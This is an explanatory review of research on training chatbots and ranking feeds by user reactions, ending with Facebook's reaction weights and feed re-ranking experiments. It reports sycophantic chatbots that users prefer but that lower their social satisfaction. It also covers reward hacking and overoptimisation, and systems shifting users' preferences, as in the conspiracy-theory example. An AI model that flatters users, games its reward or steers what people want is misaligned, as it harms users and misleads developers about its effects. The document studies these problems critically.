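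One explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which users judged their friends. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 for users of the sycophantic version. The smaller the gap, the less satisfied people were with their social lives. This resembles response-shift bias, since their friends may have been as kind as before and only seemed less so. A change in perception could still matter, because people who find their friends disappointing may eventually see less of them.

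Another possible explanation is that a flattering chatbot turns people against whoever they're discussing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 other participants and found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This is slightly at odds with the result that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict, but people can decline to apologise without blaming the other person more than before.

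The drop in social satisfaction deserves some caution because it comes from an exploratory measure. The researchers also deliberately chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to do damage. The evidence that people prefer flattery is stronger. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

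### A month with a friendly chatbot

The largest test of warmth itself is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly ones joked, described their own feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK politics.

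The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones.

| Measure | When people answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Pleasantness of current mood | After each conversation | +2.5 percentage points |
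| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | +6.0 percentage points |
| Emotional health | After the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | After the month | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

People liked the friendly versions and felt better after using them, but they were no better off a month later. The emotional health score combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score combined measures of loneliness and social connection. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so a larger average effect is very unlikely.

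The appeal of the friendly versions also faded. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies train on overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot in the long run.

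Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from their chatbot, a sign of attachment, while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. These people might well keep using the chatbot, and a company that looked only at retention would count them as satisfied.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately friendly setting, halfway between the unaltered model and the friendliest version, and fell beyond it. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unaltered model to that peak, and newer models were getting friendlier.

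The conflict between liking and wellbeing was sharper when comparing conversation topics. People who discussed emotional matters initially liked their chatbot 3.9 points more than people who discussed politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month, by 0.06 SD. Comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped people somewhat and discussing emotional matters had no effect, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of them.

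Helpfulness ratings matched later emotional health better than liking did. People rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones, in line with the later difference in emotional health. They rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful, and emotional health didn't differ between those. But asking about helpfulness instead of liking may not be enough. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful, although it left them less satisfied with their social lives.

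Ratings can also change just because people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a long questionnaire, while others used one that knew nothing about them. Repeated use affected how useful and competent people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. A company that saw its ratings change after adding a memory feature could easily attribute to the feature a change caused by familiarity.

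### Good advice, or people who were going to improve anyway

Ratings and wellbeing can rise together in the same people without one causing the other. For example, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

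People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. A company with only this information would reasonably conclude that its advice was working and that it could tell from users' ratings which advice had worked.

The hobby group's results undermine that conclusion. Its members also received suggestions, and those who followed them reported the same extra benefit and at least as large a gain in wellbeing. Following almost any suggestion may do people good, or people who were already motivated to change may follow more advice, rate it higher and improve more, whatever the chatbot tells them. Luettgau and colleagues didn't assign people to follow or ignore advice, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

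They did assign the topic. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups were the same. Personalised advice did a little better than non-personalised advice, but no better than talking about hobbies. The early dip is a reason not to read too much into immediate feelings, good or bad, because talking about a problem can be unpleasant without doing lasting harm.

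### Better than nothing, or better than another version

Some results are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a paper on why people bond with AI companions, cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a companion app designed for wellness improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it.

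In another study it cites, daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant. The comparison may have favored the human pairs, who had met briefly in person beforehand.

Heavy use over longer periods may be less benign. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI at two points in time, found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The users chose how to use the chatbot, so those whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to it for companionship. For the main question, the researchers also asked users to name a single primary use in the first survey but to rate each use in the second, which makes change over time harder to measure.

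Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from what each study compared. The wellness app did better than no app, while the trials that found no benefit from warmth or advice mostly compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. A lonely student may benefit from having a chatbot to talk to, but gain nothing more from the version that earns the most hearts. Comparisons between kinds of conversation are the relevant ones for a training signal, because training on reactions means choosing between possible replies.

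## Why can a valid signal fail once a system optimises it?

Suppose a careful study finds that replies which earn hearts tend to leave users slightly better off, and a company then trains its chatbot to earn more hearts. The study covered only replies from before this training. The training changes how the chatbot replies and may also change the users, so the study's finding may no longer hold.

The British economist Charles Goodhart saw something similar in central banking. He remarked at a 1975 conference that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. According to *goodharts law* (2018), a blog post that reproduces what appears to be his own account, relationships between monetary measures and the economy broke down worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. He meant the remark as a joke, but it became known as Goodhart's law.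 *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem independently and earlier. Campbell's version is that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more people try to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. The schools that taught to the test are an example.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. All four can affect reactions.

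Hearts depend partly on luck, such as a user's good mood or a slip of the thumb. The replies with the most hearts are usually both better and luckier than average, so they help less than their heart counts would imply. This is called regressional Goodhart. If a reply's score is its real benefit plus random noise, and the noise has twice the variance of the benefit, a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but it is fairly harmless because, as Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out, the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

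Optimising a valid signal works only if very large errors in it are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, but that the top-scoring items can get worse as their scores rise if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme benefits. Public posts are probably more at risk than private chats, because a few posts go viral for reasons that have little to do with their value.

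A measure can also work for ordinary replies and fail for unusual ones, which is called extremal Goodhart. In ordinary replies, a sentence of sympathy may be a sign of a better answer. Training could then produce replies that are almost entirely sympathy, which were too rare in the original data to show whether the pattern still held. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A system produces two common outputs, each 49% of the time, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and a bad output, with quality of 0.4, 2% of the time. The bad output scores highest because the score partly rewards an irrelevant feature. Score and quality are positively correlated at first because the bad output is so rare, but optimisation makes it more and more common.

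Causal Goodhart occurs when a system raises a measure without affecting the thing that used to make it rise. Suppose goodbyes and hearts go together because people who enjoy a conversation tend to end it with both. A chatbot that says "bye" more often, as Meta's did when trained on hearts, may collect more hearts without having better conversations. Garrabrant notes that this problem disappears if a system only selects from what already exists, so a chatbot that writes new text is more exposed to it than a feed that ranks posts.

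Feeds are more exposed to adversarial Goodhart, in which other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Publishers can write posts to provoke reactions, and ordinary users can learn that outrage gets a response. Garrabrant's suggestion of keeping the measure secret is hardly possible when everyone can see the reaction counts.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how a signal can pass a validation study and then fail. Let *R* be how strongly a reply attracts hearts, *U* its real benefit to the user, *S* the amount of flattery in it and *e* random noise. *W* is the reply's effect on wellbeing:

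R = U + S + e

W = U − 0.5 × S

Users give hearts for both real benefit and flattery, but flattery does some harm. Suppose the reaction score for a reply is *R* = *U* + *S* + *e* and its effect on wellbeing is *W* = *U* − 0.5*S*, where *U* is real benefit, *S* is flattery and *e* is noise. If *U*, *S* and *e* are independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 2, then the covariance of *R* and *W* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and their variances are 4 and 1.25. The correlation is therefore 0.5 / √(4 × 1.25), or about 0.22, which is weak but real. In a study of 200 replies, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 times.

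The company now trains the chatbot on hearts. The chatbot tries out replies with much more flattery than before, so *S* varies more widely. The last column assumes all three quantities are normally distributed.

| Variance of flattery | Correlation of *R* and *W* | Average change in *W* for each extra point of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

Users give hearts for the same reasons in every row, and just as sincerely. Only the mix of replies changes. At first, replies' high scores came equally from real benefit and flattery, but by the last row flattery contributes four times as much as benefit.

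The signal doesn't always reverse in this model. If the chatbot only chooses from its original range of replies, picking the ones with the most hearts always helps on average, however strict the choice. If flattery is useless but harmless, so that *W* equals *U*, the correlation starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.38 in the last row. For the signal to reverse, the system must find something that earns hearts, does harm and is easier to increase than real help. This is plausible because flattery raised users' ratings and lowered their satisfaction with their social lives in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. But nobody has measured the numbers in this model for a real chatbot.

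### When the system changes the user

In the worked example, users always respond to a given reply in the same way. Real users' responses may change over time, because using a feed or chatbot every day can change what they like.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on new data as behaviour changes. A model is performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it, meaning that it is the best model for the behaviour it has produced.

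Their simplest example, a biased coin, can be adapted to reactions. Suppose 60% of one group of users and 40% of another would give a heart to a sentimental post. The platform shows more of these posts to people it expects to like them, and people come to like what they often see. For every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the true rate rises 3 points above its starting value, and it falls by the same amount for every 10 points below 50%. The platform predicts 60% for the first group and observes 63%. It retrains, predicts 63%, observes 63.9%, and settles at about 64% for the first group and 36% for the second. The predictions are now exactly right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the platform has widened the difference between the groups' tastes.

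The platform could reduce its average error further by predicting 75% and 25%, even though the true rates would then be only 67.5% and 32.5%. The exaggerated predictions would make each group more uniform and therefore easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later review, distinguishes learning what people like from steering them towards something predictable, either of which can improve a platform's predictions.

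Stability therefore doesn't guarantee a good model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods will reach stability. But according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining can settle on the model that has the largest error of all when its effect on people is taken into account. Even the model with the smallest error by this measure is only good at predicting reactions, and the theory doesn't require that people be better off.

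Whether a system takes advantage of its influence depends on how engineers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this kind of shift, a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. The paper describes a simulated news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them and used the service more if they liked the top article. Some recommenders learned only in the ordinary way, while others also went through repeated rounds in which copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate. This selection improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

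The simulation shows that an extra round of selection can increase the influence even though the score stays the same. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures. The simulation can't show how large such effects are in reality, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into it. They also tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

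The rate of heart reactions on a platform could rise without anyone being better off, either because users' tastes change or because users who rarely give hearts leave.

### Which preferences should count?

If a system changes what people want, it isn't obvious whether it should serve their old wishes or their new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first step scores −100 by Bob's original standards, but each later step scores +100 by his new ones. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of these scores will therefore convert him.

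Designing a system to look only one step ahead doesn't always prevent this failure. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, but it could also influence users in slower ways. A chatbot that learns from each heart reaction separately is short-sighted in the same way as the system that chooses clickbait.

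Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count. These are six of them:

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person afterwards | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
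| The person at the start | The system has less reason to change their mind | It can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | They can still change in their own way | The AI can't help them improve on that |
| An ideal version of the person, free of bias | Their considered wishes matter most | Somebody has to decide what the ideal is |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Nobody has to choose between them | Often the only option that qualifies is to do nothing |

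Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how relying on a person's earlier wishes can fail. In their version, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. His AI assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would then hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry anyway.

Considered wishes fit the idea of wellbeing better than what someone wants at any single moment. Someone may enjoy constant reassurance and still, on reflection, want a chatbot that helps them manage without it. But a developer can't observe a considered wish directly, and if they ask users about it after months of use, the chatbot may already have influenced what those users want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one answer to this problem is right in general. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help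 each other acceptably without having solved it.

A heart records what the user thinks at that moment, so training on hearts judges a system by the user's current preferences by default. Of the possible standards, this one creates the most obvious incentive for a system to make people easier to please.

### Feeling better or answering differently

A change in the user can also affect the meaning of a score. Survey researchers say that a measure is invariant if people with the same underlying feeling give the same answers, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. In a simple form,

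answer = *a* + *b* × feeling + error

where *a* is the person's starting point on the scale and *b* is how strongly their answers respond to their feelings. Comparing scores from January and June makes sense only if *a* and *b* have stayed the same.

Suppose a user rates their life 6 out of 10 in January and 7 in June, after months with a chatbot. They may feel one point better, or they may feel the same and now call it a 7, in which case *a* has risen by one. The second case is the response shift mentioned earlier. It can come from a new standard of comparison, a change in what the person cares about, or a new understanding of the question. For example, someone who discusses worry with a chatbot every evening might decide that "satisfied" means free of worry.

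Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single score, but they partly can with a questionnaire that has several items. If sleep, energy and enjoyment usually rise and fall together, but only the answers about enjoyment have gone up, the meaning of that item has probably changed. If every answer has risen by the same amount, researchers can't tell from the questionnaire whether feelings or standards have changed. They need outside evidence, such as the vignettes about fictional people or records of how often the person sees friends. A heart is a single response, so there are no other items to compare it with. A user may give more hearts in June because the replies have improved, because they feel closer to the chatbot, or because giving hearts has become a habit.

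A response shift isn't always a mistake to correct. People who become seriously ill sometimes learn to value what they can still do, and they may be right to rate their lives higher. A shift deserves more suspicion when a company's product causes it and the company profits from the higher score. As in the problem Carroll and colleagues describe, someone still has to decide whether the old standard or the new one should count.

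### When optimisation still helps

A weak signal can still be useful. If a system shifts slightly towards replies with more hearts, average wellbeing changes in proportion to the covariance between hearts and wellbeing across its current replies. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses a similar formula to predict how a system will respond to changes in its reward model. In the worked example, the covariance starts at 0.5, so a small shift raises average wellbeing despite the weak correlation. The covariance falls to 0 when the variance of flattery reaches 2, and to −1 when the variance reaches 4. Mild optimisation therefore helps as long as the covariance stays positive, which a company can know only if it keeps measuring wellbeing.

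Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. Smaller models learned to predict its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then had a GPT-3 model write *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. As *n* grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell, following the curve

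true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

*d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original system. α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because in their model of regressional Goodhart the true score would not have fallen.

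The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. The pattern isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them perfectly, and that other errors can produce steady improvement or immediate decline. Errors among the best answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports simulations in which the score ranked the top answers in reverse order, and performance could look acceptable after a little optimisation but then collapsed. A good correlation between hearts and wellbeing across ordinary replies therefore matters less than whether excellent replies get more hearts than merely charming ones.

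Developers often limit how far a system may move from its original version, which should keep its replies close to those the validation study covered. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on this distance worked much like stopping the training early. It prevented some of the damage but didn't improve the true score at any given distance. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little to the measured distance. Starting every reply with a flattering sentence might be such a change. A limit is therefore useful if it also keeps flattery within the range the validation study covered, which a developer would have to check separately.

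The safe distance also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(log of the number of comparisons)

By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit prevents some of the possible gain and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The pattern persisted when they added random errors that changed about a third of the labels. But they again used a model in place of people, so "true score" means agreement with that model.

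A billion hearts would therefore allow somewhat more optimisation than a million, but only for earning more hearts. Gao and colleagues note that their own results likewise don't cover the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

Fresh labels have a similar limit. Engineers can collect new reactions after each round of training and use them to correct the reward model's mistakes about the new replies. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into several such rounds should raise the true score, although *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* notes that over-optimisation can persist even then. New reactions help when the reward model has wrongly predicted that users will love a strange reply. They don't help in the worked example, where users actually give hearts for flattery, because new hearts would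 only confirm the model's prediction. New measurements of wellbeing would reveal the problem, because their correlation with hearts would have turned negative.

Once the system has changed its users, asking them again what they want may not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a user who has already become a conspiracy theorist will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

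## What happened when social platforms ranked posts by reactions?

From 2017 to 2020, Facebook gave emotional reactions extra weight when it decided which posts to show people. Most of the public evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to American regulators and Congress in 2021. They describe the weights the company chose, the problems its staff found, and how the company slowly reversed the policy.

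### Five points for a reaction

In 2017 Facebook began counting each reaction as five Likes instead of one, according to the Washington Post report by Merrill and Oremus (2021), *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Engineers reasoned that choosing an emotion takes an extra step, so the post has probably made a stronger impression. Facebook also had a business reason, since people were posting and talking to each other less, and posts with many reactions tended to keep users engaged. The company often gave high weights to features it wanted people to adopt, and at one point it counted live video for up to 600 times the usual amount. In public, it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

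Early on, one staff member asked whether the new weights would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Another warned that the weights might lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

Facebook switched to ranking posts by meaningful social interactions, or MSI, in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. He cited research suggesting that talking to friends was better for people than passively watching videos. Facebook repeated this explanation to its staff in 2021 in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. But internal memos gave a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and employees feared users might eventually leave.

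The team had little more than a month to decide how much each action was worth. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they did it. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more people would post as a result. In the final scale, a Like was worth 1 point, a reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Interactions between people who weren't close counted for less, with a multiplier of 0.3 for strangers.

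Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 Likes, 10 Loves and one long comment, while a political post gets 30 Likes, 20 Angrys and six long comments. Before any multipliers, the photo earns 100 + 50 + 30 = 180 points and the political post earns 30 + 100 + 180 = 310, although about half as many people responded to it. If Angry were worth nothing, the political post would still score higher, with 210 points, because of its comments.

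By the company's own measures, the change worked for a while, slowing the decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

Although Zuckerberg spoke of wellbeing, Facebook gave a reaction five points because it was a sign of engagement. The team asked people which feedback was meaningful and calculated which feedback would make them post more, but neither exercise measured whether people who gave or received an Angry reaction were better off. Facebook's experience therefore shows what happens when a platform optimises for reactions, but not what would happen if a company sincerely tried to make users happier by learning from their reactions.

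### How Angry went from five to zero

These are the weights that Merrill and Oremus report, in multiples of a Like:

| Date | Angry | Love and Sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Wow and Haha reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation, while Love and Sad seemed safer. Other research that year found that political figures were "weaponizing" the angry reaction.

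The Angry button's ambiguity made the problem worse. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that people could use the angry face to show they disliked something. Anyone who did so would have seen more posts of the kind they disliked, because the ranking counted an Angry reaction as a strong vote in favour.

In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew an unusually large share of angry reactions. An angry reaction could now raise a post's score in one part of the system and lower it in another. The documents don't make clear where Facebook used this demotion or what it achieved. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal file on another test, which used the predicted chance of an angry reaction to reduce Angry's influence on ranking.

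Facebook could demote a post it thought harmful by halving its score, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

In July 2019, Facebook staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a Like or to zero. A later proposal would have kept Love and Sad at a weight of four because they were safer. The company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. An employee later explained that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to distinguish between reactions "and hence different emotions". Some of this caution was principled. Employees had pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But weighting all reactions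 equally wasn't neutral either, because Facebook had already decided that an angry reaction was worth several times as much as a Like, and the people who pressed Angry hadn't agreed to that.

The deciding factor was research showing that users consistently disliked getting Angrys on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, set Angry to zero. That last change was partly about appearances. According to a July 2020 planning document that Metz quotes, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

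After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active on Facebook as before.

### How much blame the weights deserve

The result on activity is the most striking, because it means that the points for Angry weren't increasing engagement by 2020. The evidence on content is harder to interpret, because Merrill and Oremus give no figures for how far misinformation or violence fell, and Facebook changed other weights in the same overhaul. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had each been worth 15 Likes and which people had been using to push posts up the feed. None of the reported results concerns how users felt.

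Angry was also the rarest reaction. People pressed it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for Love and 63 billion for Like, according to a 2020 document. Reason (2021) used the first two figures to argue that press coverage was incomplete, since Facebook boosted Love just as much. At five points each, a week's Love reactions would be worth 55 billion points and its Angry reactions about 2 billion, less than 2% of the total for the three buttons.

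The weight could still do harm. Ranking depends on the differences between posts, and Angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of posts, so they could determine which news stories people saw even as a tiny share of all feedback. In the example above, they supply 100 of the political post's 310 points and none of the photo's.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* defends the engineers more broadly. The Post's headline could leave readers thinking that Facebook weighted anger above happiness, when it had weighted all five reactions equally. Techdirt argues that the company had a new signal, could not know the right weight for it, made a reasonable guess, and corrected it when it went wrong. Oremus responded that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions become the status quo.

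Techdirt is right about the headline, and a first guess at a weight is bound to be uncertain. It is less convincing on how quickly Facebook acted. Merrill and Oremus report that the 2018 cut lowered every reaction to four, not just Angry as Techdirt says, and Metz also found that all the reactions still had equal weights in December 2019. About three years passed between the first warnings and the final cut, and during that time the company turned down proposals to treat Angry differently. Engineers can correct a bad weight in minutes once someone decides to, but Facebook took years because it had to gather evidence of harm and then agree that the harm mattered more than the reasons for leaving the formula alone.

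### How publishers and politicians responded

Many publishers lost readers because of the 2018 change. In the first half of that year, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and by 46% at Breitbart, a right-wing news site, compared with the previous six months. Publishers therefore had good reason to find out which posts ranked higher under the new system.

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care struggled to get noticed. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers found something similar in November 2018. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they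 had more negative comments, as did posts linking to others among the 13 publishers they checked. The researchers warned that some publishers would maximise profits "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

Publishers could also study reactions directly. CrowdTangle was a Facebook-owned tool that tracked popular posts. Its help page, *Ranking by Facebook Reactions*, explained how to sort posts by any one reaction and get an alert when a post went viral for that reaction. The tool could help an editor find the funniest video of the week or see which stories were making people angriest.

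Political parties told Facebook much the same thing as Peretti had. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz cite research showing that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

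Parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices, and some of this behaviour began before MSI. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report that highly partisan publishers were already especially good at provoking anger. The complaints are good evidence that publishers adapt to what a ranking rewards, but they are weaker evidence about reactions because most of them concerned comments and reshares. A platform that gave points for Loves would presumably get more posts designed to earn them, such as puppies and staged acts of kindness, though these would do less damage than insults.

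### How users respond

Ordinary users want responses too, so a reaction to a post gives the platform information and also gives the author a small reward. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who had received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Experiments with 240 participants suggested that the feedback itself taught people to do this. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already normal, users paid less attention to the feedback, probably because they could see what was expected of them.

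*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) reports that, in four large datasets, models first developed to explain how animals learn from rewards could account for when people posted. In an experiment that varied how often participants received likes, the timing of their posts changed as the models predicted. In related work, Brady and colleagues studied what people post rather than how soon they post again.

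Politicians may face different rewards. Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, found that negative posts by public figures spread more than those by ordinary users. If this holds for politicians, a party would learn to be negative faster than most of its supporters.

People who learn to write angrier posts don't necessarily feel angrier. Brady and colleagues measured outrage in the text of posts, as an outside reader would. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (2024) used people's own reports of feeling angry, disgusted and repulsed. The same person reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter than when they hadn't. But the study didn't randomly assign people to use Twitter, and people may open it because something outrageous has happened.

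The best-known experiment on whether feeds change feelings is Facebook's own. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* describes this kind of contagion as a reader's emotion becoming more like the poster's. For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some positive posts out of one group's feeds and some negative posts out of another's. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and many critics objected that the company had not asked their permission. Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but only by about 0.1 percentage points. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations.

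The experiment's measure of emotion is as controversial as its ethics. A program counted emotional words, so it would count the "happy" in "I am not happy" as positive. Kross and colleagues later found that such counts didn't predict how Facebook users said they felt. Someone who sees little good news from friends might also post little of their own out of tact, without feeling any worse. But a measure this crude can also hide a real effect. The experiment shows that a feed can slightly change the words people write, but not how much, if at all, their feelings changed.

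### Experiments that re-rank the feed

Outside researchers can rearrange a platform's posts in a volunteer's browser, even though they can't edit its ranking formula. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers then showed some people more of the high-scoring posts and others fewer. In occasional survey questions placed in the feed, people who saw more of these posts reported more anger and sadness straight away. Over ten days, the changes also shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

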